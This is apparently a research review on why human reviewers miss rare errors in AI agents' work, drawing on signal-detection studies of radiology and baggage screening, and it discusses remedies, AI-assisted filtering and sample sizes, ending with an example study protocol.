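If reviewers never learn which errors they missed, rarity could affect them as little as it affected the drivers without feedback. In the projection, an effect of that size lowers the hit rate from 54% to 49%.

That estimate suits reviewers who have no other way of knowing the error rate. When people do know it, the effect can be large even without feedback. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from Trueblood and colleagues, who told students the share of blast cells before each block but gave them no feedback in the main part of the experiment. At 10% prevalence, students missed 51.1% of the blast cells on average, a higher share than at 50% prevalence. An employee who has read that an agent succeeds 90% of the time has similar, though less exact, information.

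### The stakes are higher at work

People might search harder for an error that could cost their company money than for one in an experiment. In the formula for the best criterion, more harmful misses can cancel the effect of rarity. To cancel a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10%, an employee would have to consider a miss nine times as bad, relative to a false alarm, as participants in the experiment did.

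That could be true of a wrong bank transfer, but the employee who approves it may not be the one who loses the money. Flagging an error also takes effort. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required some participants to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants flagged fewer suggestions, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, which is what a higher criterion would produce. In most jobs, a reviewer who finds an error has to do much more than type a number. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, although a larger reward might have. The radiologists' decisions affected patients' lives, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

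### Participants may be careless or inexpert

Studies could also understate detection. Participants don't need the aquarium tickets or the timetable program, and may rush to finish. People who ask an agent for something they want will often know more about it, and can notice a mistake later when they use the result.

Participants' expertise could matter as much as rarity. Because z(H) = d′/2 − c, an increase of one unit in d′ offsets a rise of 0.5 in the criterion. In the coding study, beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. These rates differ by 1.1 in z, slightly more than the largest shift in the projection. Both groups were small, but if a study's participants know much less than the employees who do the same work, the study could underestimate the employees' hit rate even for rare errors.

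However, experiments also make people more careful than usual. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* notes that its participants knew the purpose of the research and had no time limit, and that both may have helped them spot phishing emails. The explicit question that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked about each answer may have had a similar effect. Some employees will study an agent's report for longer than those participants could, and others will forward it after reading the first paragraph.

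## What helps reviewers catch rare errors?

Some remedies make reviewers more willing to object, which also produces more false alarms, while others make errors easier to tell from correct work. In the projection above, reviewers whose criterion has risen by one unit catch about two of the ten errors in 1,000 tasks and raise eight or nine false alarms. If a remedy reverses that rise, they catch 3.6 more errors and raise about 74 more false alarms, or roughly 21 for each extra error caught. If a remedy instead raises d′ by one unit, they catch 1.6 more errors and their false alarms fall to about two.

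Most remedies researchers have tested lower the criterion, which makes sense because rarity mainly raises it. But lowering the criterion is worthwhile only if a missed error is bad enough to justify the extra false alarms.

### Showing reviewers more errors

Many airports add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they caught them. Experiments by Judith Gelernter, reported by Carnegie Mellon University in 2013, suggest that screeners detect threats better if they routinely have to respond to simulated ones. Nobody knows how many real weapons screeners miss, so it is hard to say how much this helps in a working airport.

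Wolfe and colleagues tested a more concentrated version in their 2007 baggage experiments. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the procedure in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. At ten points, they also searched a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and received feedback on those. Their miss rate was no higher in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. They raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same.

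According to Peltier and Becker, only the bursts helped people find rare targets, out of seven manipulations in the 2007 experiments. Making people answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having them search in pairs. But the bursts add a lot of work, since people have to search 400 extra bags for every 1,000.

Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar result in a study of newly trained airport screeners. They performed better in a block with many threats, and the improvement carried over to a later block in which threats were rare again. Chen and Howe note that bursts also raised d′ in that study and in one of cytologists, so bursts may sometimes improve people's ability to tell targets from non-targets as well as their willingness to object. They also say the effect wears off within a few dozen trials, which is hard to reconcile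 with Wolfe's skin-lesion study, in which a block with feedback still influenced people's answers hours later.

Feedback on a stream with few targets raises the criterion, unlike feedback on a burst, so *When experience does not promote expertise* finds no support for such feedback as a remedy.

The extra targets may also need to resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 experiments, people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Peltier and Becker do not count the tool result as a success. Planting arithmetic mistakes in an agent's work might therefore do little to help reviewers notice that the agent has deleted the wrong file.

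### Catch trials or a second reader?

Chen and Howe wanted a remedy that would not wear off. Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third if they disagree. Chen and Howe asked whether the time spent on second readings would be better used for planted targets. In their test, one person read each image, and the time saved went to "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the overall prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the catch trials because a clinic could not hide them from its radiologists.

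Chen and Howe ran two experiments, each with 14 people as first readers and 20 as reviewers of flagged images. One used letters on a noisy background and the other used fuzzy discs that imitated tumours. In both, catch trials made people more willing to report a target than double reading did. With the letters, there was weak evidence that sensitivity also improved. With the discs, sensitivity showed no sign of improving, and false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. They concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

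Catch trials were compared with double reading, so they may still improve on a single reader working without help. The criterion shifted even though people knew about the catch trials, so an employer could openly plant errors in agents' work.

If 1% of tasks contain a real error, adding ten tasks with planted errors to every 100 real tasks would raise the prevalence to 10%. Raising it to 50% would take 98. If adding ten lowered the criterion of the reviewers in the projection by half a unit, they would catch 3.5 errors in 1,000 real tasks instead of 1.9. But they would also raise about 30 false alarms instead of eight or nine, and would have to review 100 extra tasks. The employer would also need a way to withdraw missed planted errors before anyone acted on them.

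### Pressure, appeals and rewards

In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) asked volunteers without medical training to search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. After each block of mammograms, the researchers told one group of 20 volunteers that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real results. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they took longer to decide that there was no cancer and raised more false alarms. Their criterion fell, and their sensitivity did not change. Telling another group that it was doing better than average had no effect.

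Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, suggest that people try to keep their misses and false alarms about equal, so someone who believes they have missed a lot would flag more. When Kunar and colleagues told people that they were making too many errors of both kinds, false alarms rose anyway, and misses did not fall significantly.

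An employer who lied to reviewers about their results would soon lose their trust. But with planted errors, the employer could truthfully tell reviewers what share they had missed.

Appeals to people's sense of responsibility had mixed results. In another experiment by Kunar and colleagues, some people read a passage that described the harm misdiagnosis causes and urged them to search as well as they could. They missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral passage, and their false alarms did not measurably increase. Their criterion fell, however, so false alarms may have risen by too little to detect with only 20 people in each group. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find rare letters, apparently by raising sensitivity, but did not help them find cancers. These experiments lasted one session, so they do not show whether an appeal would still work after months on the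 job.

Rewards can help if they favour the rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people searched for three targets of differing prevalence and collected points towards a £25 lottery. They found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when rarer targets were worth more points, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which rewards restored detection of rare targets, and two studies with contradictory findings.

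A bonus for overall accuracy could lead reviewers to miss more errors, because at 1% prevalence they can maximize accuracy by approving almost everything. The emissions experiment used this kind of bonus, and it made no difference.

People miss only slightly fewer rare targets when they are being watched. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had 100 students search for tools with and without two video cameras pointed at them. At 2% prevalence, they missed 33.4% of the tools without the cameras and 30.7% with them, and their false alarms did not change significantly. Without cameras, the criterion rose from 0.19 at 50% prevalence to 1.24 at 2%. With cameras, it was 1.19 at 2%, so filming reversed about a twentieth of that rise.

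### Asking how likely an error is

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how likely the reviewer thinks an error is, so a reviewer who thinks it is 40% likely and one who thinks it is 2% likely will both say "fine". Epping and colleagues tested whether asking for probabilities would help. They ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images.

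Participants looked for blast cells in two sets of images. In the set that the researchers wanted labelled, 20% of the cells were blast cells, and participants got no feedback. The other set, which made up a third of all the images, had known answers, and participants got feedback on it. Blast cells made up 20% of the cells in this feedback set for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability with a slider.

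When 20% of the feedback cells were blast cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the main set and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. When 50% of the feedback cells were blast cells, individuals missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms. Prevalence in the main set was the same for everyone, so changing the feedback alone shifted the balance between the two errors.

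Epping and colleagues then combined nine people's judgements of each image. With 20% blast cells in the feedback, combining yes-or-no answers left 28% of the blast cells undetected. Averaging the probabilities did better. The researchers also tried to correct the probabilities with the formula

ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β,

where p is the original estimate and f(p) the corrected one. The number α spreads the estimates out or pulls them together, and β moves them all up or down. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the images with known answers.

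Correcting each person's estimates separately increased misses. Individuals missed about 58% of the blast cells, with false alarms at about 3%, and averaging the estimates of nine people still left about 55% missed. But the averages were wrong in a consistent way. About three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed a blast cell.

A second correction, this time to the averages, moved many of those images above 50%. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1.67, an average of 36% becomes 75%, while 10% becomes only 37%. After this correction, the crowd missed about 9% of the blast cells, and its false-alarm rate was still only about 3%.

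The second correction shifts every average but keeps the images in the same order, so it changes the criterion and not the sensitivity. It added few false alarms because combining nine people's judgements had already separated the two kinds of cell well. The final error rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.2, compared with roughly 1.5 for one person answering yes or no. If the nine people's errors had been independent, averaging could have raised d′ to about 4.4, so people probably tended to misjudge the same cells.

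Most employers couldn't afford nine reviewers for every agent task, but they could ask one reviewer to estimate how likely an error is and have a colleague check every task rated above, say, 20%. This would lower the effective criterion without having to change the reviewer's attitude. Correcting the estimates would require tasks with known answers. If errors planted in those tasks were easier to spot than the agent's own, the correction would be too small.

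### When more reviewers miss more errors

Epping and colleagues show why having several people review each task and following the majority can increase misses when errors are rare. Suppose three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors. The majority misses an error if all three miss it (0.6³ = 21.6%) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%), so it misses 64.8% in total. In general, a majority vote increases misses if each reviewer misses more than half of the errors and reduces them if each misses fewer than half.

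If the same reviewers each flag 3% of the correct tasks, the results under different rules are:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 3% | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| Two of three must object | 65% | 0.3% | 2.41 | 1.59 |
| One objection out of three is enough | 22% | 8.7% | 2.14 | 0.29 |

A majority vote of three reviewers distinguishes errors from correct work better than one reviewer does, but it misses more errors because requiring two objections raises the criterion for flagging one. Acting on any single objection catches far more errors, but the false-alarm rate is nearly three times that of one reviewer.

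Epping and colleagues found this pattern in data from students who looked for blast cells without feedback. At 10% prevalence, individuals missed just over half of the blast cells, and the crowd missed more as its size grew from one to seven.

Real reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, so extra reviewers add less than the table suggests. In the coding study, one of 12 people repaired the timetable defect. Three reviewers chosen at random from those 12 would include that person a quarter of the time. Experiments have given mixed results on how much double reading helps. Chen and Howe report that a pair in the 2007 experiments missed no fewer targets than its better member, but Kunar and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which double reading reduced misses of rare targets.

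### Help from an AI reviewer

AI advice can raise reviewers' sensitivity because an AI system can detect problems that a person overlooks. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI advice raised the area under readers' ROC curve from 0.69 to 0.90, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.7 to 1.8. But readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm.

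Reliance on a computer's advice is a particular problem when targets are rare and people are already inclined to judge that nothing is wrong. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people looking for rare cancers were more likely to misjudge a cancer outside the area a computer had marked. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced such marks with a written message beside the mammogram. In four experiments with 152 people in total, each person saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The simulated AI flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

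Overall, people missed more cancers when the AI had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms on images it had flagged. They missed the fewest cancers when the AI marked suspicious images "Cancer Present" and left the others unmarked. They relied on the AI more when it gave a verdict on every image. An AI that reviews agents' work might therefore do better to flag only the suspicious tasks, without marking the others as fine.

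Some of this effect is reasonable, although Patterson and Kunar describe it as over-reliance. About 18% of the flagged images contained a cancer, compared with 5% of the rest, so a sensible reader would need less evidence to decide that a flagged image shows cancer. The experiments had no group without AI, so they do not show whether the messages improved detection overall. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), reporting on a study of radiologists by Taib and colleagues, warns that images without a flag may be the riskiest, because radiologists may search them less thoroughly.

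AI advice raised reviewers' hit rate in some studies and lowered it in another. In two studies covered by the review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, it raised radiologists' hit rate by 5% to 13% for lung nodules that needed action, but lowered the share of other scans they correctly passed by 3% to 6%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that, for a set of mammograms with unusually many cancers, AI support lowered the hit rate by 7%, raised the share of healthy cases correctly passed by 28%, and cut reading time by 38%.

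Wolfe's laboratory in Boston has registered an experiment on how changes in prevalence affect people who use AI as a second reader. PlainTrial, a website that summarises clinical trial records, lists it as completed, with a target of 12 participants. The laboratory does not appear to have published the results.

Benk and Miller gave some participants tools for exploring the evidence. Unlike recommendations, these tools did not significantly change the criterion. Participants with the tools averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

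### When the AI reviewer objects too much

If an AI reviewer rejects too much correct work, people have to check its objections. Longer traces made some of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested more likely to reject correct work. Across all five, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one.

When the models rejected correct work, they most often said that they could not tell which restaurant a customer review described. This complaint accounted for about 60% of false alarms, and it disappeared when Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant's name. With the most detailed trace, labels cut the false-alarm rate by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three models most affected by traces. The models still caught at least 95% of the errors, so the labels made correct work easier to recognise without hiding errors. Even with labels, though,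 these three models raised more false alarms as the trace became more detailed.

In Chen and colleagues' study, a detailed trace reduced misses from 1.4% to zero but caused more false alarms. They calculate that, with their even mix of correct and faulty work, the trace is worth the extra false alarms only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of the recommendations were faulty and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad.

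They suggest shortening or removing the trace before a susceptible model reviews the work. This is reasonable if the model can check the answer against the original evidence, as it could in their experiment. But if an agent has changed files or sent emails, the record of its actions may be the only evidence of a mistake, so it would be safer to remove the agent's commentary and keep the log of what it did.

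### Sending people only the suspicious work

If an AI filter passes only suspicious tasks to people, much as Cursor's automatic reviewer already does with single actions, they have less to review and see errors more often. Suppose that a filter sends on 90% of the faulty tasks and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 tasks with 100 errors, people would see 1,080 tasks, 90 of them faulty. If reviewers then behave as in the projection for 10% prevalence, the results are:

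| | People review everything | People review flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed | 10,000 | 1,080 |
| Prevalence among those tasks | 1% | 8.3% |
| Errors caught | 19 | 31 |
| Errors that reviewers see and miss | 81 | 59 |
| Errors that no person sees | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms by reviewers | About 85 | About 30 |

Reviewers would catch more errors with about a tenth of the work. The table's figures are somewhat too favorable, because flagged correct tasks probably look more suspicious than most correct tasks and so are harder to tell from faulty ones.

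The advantage also depends on a good filter. In this example, reviewers catch about 35% of the errors they see instead of 19%, so the total caught rises only if the filter sends them more than about 54% of all errors. The confidence score for database queries discussed earlier would not be good enough, because it stopped correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. Reviewers would see a prevalence of only about 1.2%, and more than half of the errors would never reach them.

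*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* found that when no ophthalmologist looked at images the AI had passed, the hit rate fell for diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, but not for blocked veins in the retina. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the lost cases of diabetic retinopathy for little extra work, but few of the lost cases of macular degeneration, despite much more work. The study suggests that people should also check some of the borderline images that the AI passes.

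Another option is to have one person review every case and let an AI replace the second reviewer on some of them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* simulated this with mammograms. One version reduced the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that two human readers had found. A more selective version reduced it by 37% and missed none.

A low share of targets among passed cases can make a filter look better than it is. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that in typical emergency departments, fewer than 2% of the scans that the AI passed contained a bleed. If only 1% of all scans contained one, a filter that passed every scan would also achieve a figure below 2%. In the example with 10,000 tasks, only 0.11% of the tasks that people never see are faulty.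 A random check of 100 of them would have about a one in ten chance of including a faulty one.

### Training and dividing the work

Few experiments have directly tried to improve people's sensitivity to rare targets. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless item rather than threats. Four experiments showed that people could search simulated baggage effectively after this training. The approach might suit agent review, where errors are hard to predict. A reviewer who knows what each step of a sound price comparison looks like might notice an unusual step without having seen that mistake before.

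Reviewers can also divide the search by type of error. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different type than when everyone looked for all types. For an agent's report, one reviewer could check the figures against their sources while another checked whether the agent had met every requirement. Each would have less to keep in mind, but both could miss an error that belonged to neither job.

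### Which remedies have researchers tried on agents' work?

Researchers have tried a few related measures on agents' work, but only where errors were common. In the coding study, people saw results between the two rounds, which resembles a burst with feedback, but the defects did not become rare afterwards. Magentic-UI redesigned its trace to make errors easier to see, but the hit rate did not change.

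Researchers have also tested AI reviewers. Lijo's reviewer checked more when its prompt gave a higher error rate, and Chen and colleagues used labels to reduce false alarms. An employer can apply both remedies by changing a prompt or a data format, whereas human reviewers may not adjust as readily to a stated error rate.

In the table, "no clear change" means the researchers found no reliable difference, and a dash means the published accounts give no usable figure.

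| Remedy | Sensitivity | Criterion | False alarms | Tried on agents' work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of common targets with feedback | Unchanged in one study, higher in two | Lower | More | Something similar, with frequent errors |
| Catch trials instead of a second reader | No clear change | Lower | Nearly tripled in one of two experiments | No |
| False feedback about misses | No clear change | Lower | More | No |
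| Stressing the importance of the task | No clear change | Lower | No clear change | No |
| Larger rewards for rarer targets | — | — | — | No |
| Filming people | No clear change | Slightly lower | No clear change | No |
| Averaging nine probabilities, then correcting the average | Higher | Lower than before the correction | About 3% | No |
| AI advice to human readers | Higher in the ultrasound study | Lower after a flag | More on wrongly flagged items | Not with rare errors |
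| Labels that link evidence to each option | Higher | Less inclined to reject | Fewer | Yes, with AI reviewers |
| AI filter before human review | Depends on the filter | Probably lower | Fewer if the filter is good | In use for single actions |

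## How can a study measure the catching of rare errors?

Researchers have hardly tested these remedies on agents that seldom make mistakes, and cost is one likely reason. Only items that contain an error count towards a hit rate, so when errors are rare, most of the reviewing that a study pays for doesn't help to estimate that rate.

### What rarity costs

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula by Buderer for the number of cases a study needs. At 95% confidence, it is

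n = 1.96² × H × (1 − H) / (L² × p),

where H is the expected hit rate, L the margin of error on either side and p the prevalence. To know a hit rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, a study needs about 96 reviewed errors. The number of reviews depends on how many correct tasks come with them:

| Prevalence | Reviews needed | Hours, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 16 |
| 10% | 960 | 80 |
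| 2% | 4,800 | 400 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 800 |

Halving the margin to five points would quadruple every figure.

The formula treats all reviews as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The usual adjustment, which *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* also gives, multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. Here m is the number of observations per person, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If each person's reviews include ten errors and the ICC is 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many errors, or about 182. At 1% prevalence, that means more than 1,500 hours of reviewing.

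Malhotra and Indrayan warn that their method does not apply to testing a hypothesis, such as whether people catch fewer errors when errors are rare. The number of errors needed for such a test depends on the size of the drop. If people catch 54% of common errors, as in the third Magentic-UI study, a study needs about 26 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 19%. It needs about 104 in each group for a drop to 35%, and about 1,560 for a drop to 49%, the rate projected for reviewers without feedback.

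Most researchers avoid these difficulties by including many errors. For example, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis* describes a plan for 18 readers to each examine 500 X-rays, half of them abnormal, which would give the study an 85% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy. If only 1% of the X-rays were abnormal, each reader would have to examine 25,000 to see 250 abnormal ones.

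### Where to put the errors

The cleanest way to test the effect of rarity is to give different people the same critical errors and vary how many other errors they see. For example, two groups might each review 50 tasks, with the same faulty task in the same position. Half of the other tasks are faulty for one group, and none are for the other. If the groups catch the critical error at different rates, its difficulty cannot be the reason. However, the group with many errors also gets more practice at recognising them, so the design measures the combined effect of expectation and practice.

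Testing the same people at several levels of prevalence requires fewer participants. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example* describes the plan for an experiment on AI as a second reader, which Wolfe's laboratory registered. Each of 12 people judges arrays of coloured shapes at 10%, 33%, 67% and 90% prevalence, with and without a simulated AI, completing 1,760 trials including practice. At five minutes per trial, that would take each person 147 hours. The order of the blocks also matters, because expectations can carry over from one block of trials to the next, as they did in the skin-lesion study.

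The plan also gives a good reason to test remedies at more than one prevalence. In two earlier experiments in the series, people did better with the AI second reader than without it when half of the cases were bad, but significantly worse when only 10% were. Testing only at 50% would have led to recommending a tool that makes people perform worse when targets are rare.

A study can also give reviewers a long run of correct work followed by a single error. This resembles the situation that worries employers most, and it shows how people respond to an agent's first failure. But each person provides only one observation, because the first error changes what they expect afterwards. The error also comes late, so researchers need a comparison group that has worked just as long but seen many errors, to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of time on the task.

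Researchers can also spread the work over many people who each see few errors. The phone game that Mitroff and Biggs used had provided data from about 200 million searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science, and later about 1.5 billion. With that many searches, researchers can estimate hit rates for targets that almost never appear. The design works less well if each person does only a few tasks. At 2% prevalence, about 82% of people who review ten tasks will see no error, and ten tasks are too few for them to learn how rare errors are. The results then mostly reflect what people already believed about how common errors are.

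Planting errors in live work tests people while they do their real jobs, but it is laborious. In the hospital study, Evans and colleagues had to invent names and identity numbers for the patients, attach suitable records and block the planted cases from official interpretation. They could not control who read which case, and each radiologist saw only about eight, so they treated all 14 radiologists as a single observer. They think a routine version of the method could help hospitals audit their radiologists.

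An employer who planted errors in an agent's work would need the reviewers' consent, a rule on whether the results could affect anyone's job, and a way to withdraw any planted errors that reviewers miss. Planting errors also raises their prevalence, so researchers can add only a few at a time. Because nobody knows for certain which ordinary tasks are correct, researchers also have to plant some tasks they have verified as correct, as Evans and colleagues did with 50 healthy cases.

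Evans and colleagues suggest a follow-up study that would add some cases to ordinary screening and others to the later stage where doctors examine suspicious cases, since cancer is much more common there. This design would suit agents well. Researchers could add some cases to the ordinary review queue and others to the queue of tasks that an AI filter has flagged. Reviewers would then be doing real work at both levels of prevalence, though a flag might also influence them in ways unrelated to prevalence.

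A study of live work can also measure how often reviewers catch rare errors without planting cases. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, describe a trial in the Dutch screening programme. At least 20 radiologists each use a tablet to rate the probability of cancer in about 2,000 real cases, and the researchers compare the ratings with what later happened to the patients. If 0.5% of the women have cancer, about 200 of the 40,000 ratings will be for women with cancer. An employer could similarly record reviewers' ratings and have specialists audit a sample of tasks later. The sample would have to include approved tasks, because those contain the errors that reviewers missed.

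### Correct items and the location of the error

Every study needs both correct and faulty items, because people differ in which answer they prefer. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes a fingerprint test in which experts said "different" more often than "same", while novices did the opposite. The experts' advantage would look too large in a test with only non-matching prints and too small in one with only matching prints.

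A reviewer can also reject a faulty task for the wrong reason. Suppose reviewers find the actual error in 50% of faulty tasks, and object for irrelevant reasons to 8% of the rest and to 8% of correct tasks. Their hit rate will be 54%, including four points of lucky hits. If reviewers object less when errors are rare, they will also have fewer lucky hits, and the hit rate will fall by more than actual detection does.

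Researchers can avoid this by asking reviewers to mark the faulty step and say what is wrong with it. But in the emissions experiment, people rejected less often when rejecting took more work. Researchers could balance the effort by requiring reviewers who approve a task to name the step they checked most closely. A correct task has no error to locate, so researchers still have to calculate d′ and c from the approve-or-reject verdicts and report the share of correctly located errors separately.

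### When someone catches none or all of the errors

A person who reviews 100 tasks at 2% prevalence has only two errors to catch, so their hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers have to adjust rates of 0% and 100% before they can calculate d′ for that person. The log-linear rule, used in the recount of the third Magentic-UI study, adds half a case to all four counts, even when none of them is zero. The 1/(2N) rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items the rate is based on. With two errors, the log-linear rule turns a hit rate of 0% into 17%, and the 1/(2N) rule turns it into 25%.

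If the person also flags five of the 98 correct tasks, the results are:

| Errors caught | d′, log-linear rule | d′, 1/(2N) rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 1 of 2 | 1.59 | 1.64 |
| 2 of 2 | 2.56 | 2.31 |

With two errors to find, a reviewer whose true hit rate is 54% will miss both 21% of the time and catch both 29% of the time. The same person could therefore look almost incompetent or highly skilled by luck alone.

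Both rules bias z(H) towards zero, the value for a hit rate of 50%, and averaging many people's scores doesn't remove this bias. If the true hit rate falls from 54% to 19%, z(H) falls by 0.98. With two errors per person, the average corrected score falls by only 0.68 under the log-linear rule, which understates the drop by about a third, and by 0.47 under the 1/(2N) rule, which understates it by about half.

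They can also create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two groups both catch 84% of errors, but people in one group see 50 errors each and people in the other see only two. Under the log-linear rule, the average d′ will be about 0.3 lower in the group that saw two. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that rarity makes people worse at recognising errors.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules in simulations with 20 to 400 trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. In one case with 100 trials, a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. With two errors to catch and a low hit rate, even the log-linear rule can overestimate d′, so a study with so few errors can't rely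 on it to underestimate.

### Checking for unequal variance

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence varies as much among faulty items as among correct ones. Confidence ratings allow researchers to check this. If reviewers say how sure they are of each verdict, their answers form a scale from "certainly an error" to "certainly fine", and every point on the scale can serve as a cut-off. Suppose the ratings give these rates:

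| What counts as "error" | H | F | z(H) | z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only confident objections | 30% | 2% | −0.52 | −2.05 |
| All objections | 54% | 8% | 0.10 | −1.41 |
| Objections and hesitant approvals | 76% | 25% | 0.71 | −0.67 |

The ROC curve plots H against F. Plotting z(H) against z(F) instead gives the zROC, which is a straight line if both distributions are normal. Its slope is the standard deviation of the evidence for correct items divided by that for faulty items, so a slope of 1 means equal variance. Here the slope is about 0.89, so the standard deviation is about 12% larger for faulty items.

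Slopes below 1 are common. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* reports a median of 0.86 in a detection experiment, and Mass General Brigham gives about 0.6 as typical of visual search. The slope for agents' errors could well be low too, because some errors are obvious and others are almost invisible.

A low slope can make a pure change of criterion look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and reviewers start at 54% hits and 8% false alarms. If they become cautious enough to cut false alarms to 0.9%, their hit rate falls to about 31%. The earlier projection of 19% assumed equal variance. The usual formula would then show d′ rising from 1.5 to about 1.9, although the reviewers are no better at telling faulty work from correct. The small rise in d′ among the students who searched for a T among L shapes might have the same cause. If their sensitivity stayed the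 same, their two pairs of rates imply a slope of about 0.76.

Confidence ratings also reduce the need for corrections. Hautus suggests merging neighbouring points on the scale until no rate is 0 or 1. Merging helps little if a person has seen only two errors, so it is best to estimate the slope from the group that saw the most errors.

### Modelling people and errors together

A multilevel model avoids calculating a separate d′ for each person. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, show how to do this for people who judge whether others are lying. Applied to agents, the basic equation is

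z(probability of saying "error") = −c + d′ × x,

where x is ½ for a faulty task and −½ for a correct one. Putting in the two values of x gives the formulas for z(H) and z(F) from the first section. The model then allows c and d′ to differ between people, and allows each item to attract more or fewer objections than average.

To test the effect of rarity, researchers add prevalence to the equation both as a main effect, which measures the change in the criterion, and as an interaction with x, which measures the change in sensitivity. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses the same structure to compare two groups among 200 students, but with three levels of certainty instead of a yes-or-no answer.

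The model needs no correction for people who caught none or all of the errors, because it estimates each person's values partly from everyone else's. But a person who has seen only two errors still provides very little information about their sensitivity.

Including the items matters because errors can differ in difficulty as much as the silent defects in the coding study did. A study with few distinct errors could get almost any hit rate, depending on which ones it used. Zloteanu and Vuorre argue that ignoring such differences makes results look more precise than they are. In their example, which uses artificial data modelled on a real experiment, 106 people each judge 40 videos. Even with 4,240 judgements, the 95% interval for d′ runs from −0.35 to 0.38.

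### An example protocol

The following study would test whether people who check a computer-use agent's work change their criterion for reporting an error when the agent makes errors in 50%, 10% or 2% of its tasks.

The researchers collect 100 web tasks, such as comparing prices or finding a product that meets several requirements. They run the agent repeatedly until they have one correct and one faulty result for each task. They use the agent's own errors because planted ones may be easier to find. Two people independently check every result, and the researchers drop any task on which the two disagree. Reviewers see saved copies of the web pages so the right answer can't change during the study.

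The study has 360 participants in 120 sets of three. The members of a set review the same 50 tasks in the same order, but one member sees 25 faulty results, another sees five and the third sees one. The third member's only error is called the critical error, and all three members see it at the same position, somewhere between task 31 and task 50. The results of the three tasks before it are correct for everyone, because a recent error might make people more alert. The study uses 40 different critical errors, and three sets see each one.

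At five minutes per task, each person works for a little over four hours, in five sessions on different days. The whole study takes 1,500 hours of reviewing. Each group provides 120 reviews of critical errors and 3,000 reviews of tasks that were correct for all three members of a set.

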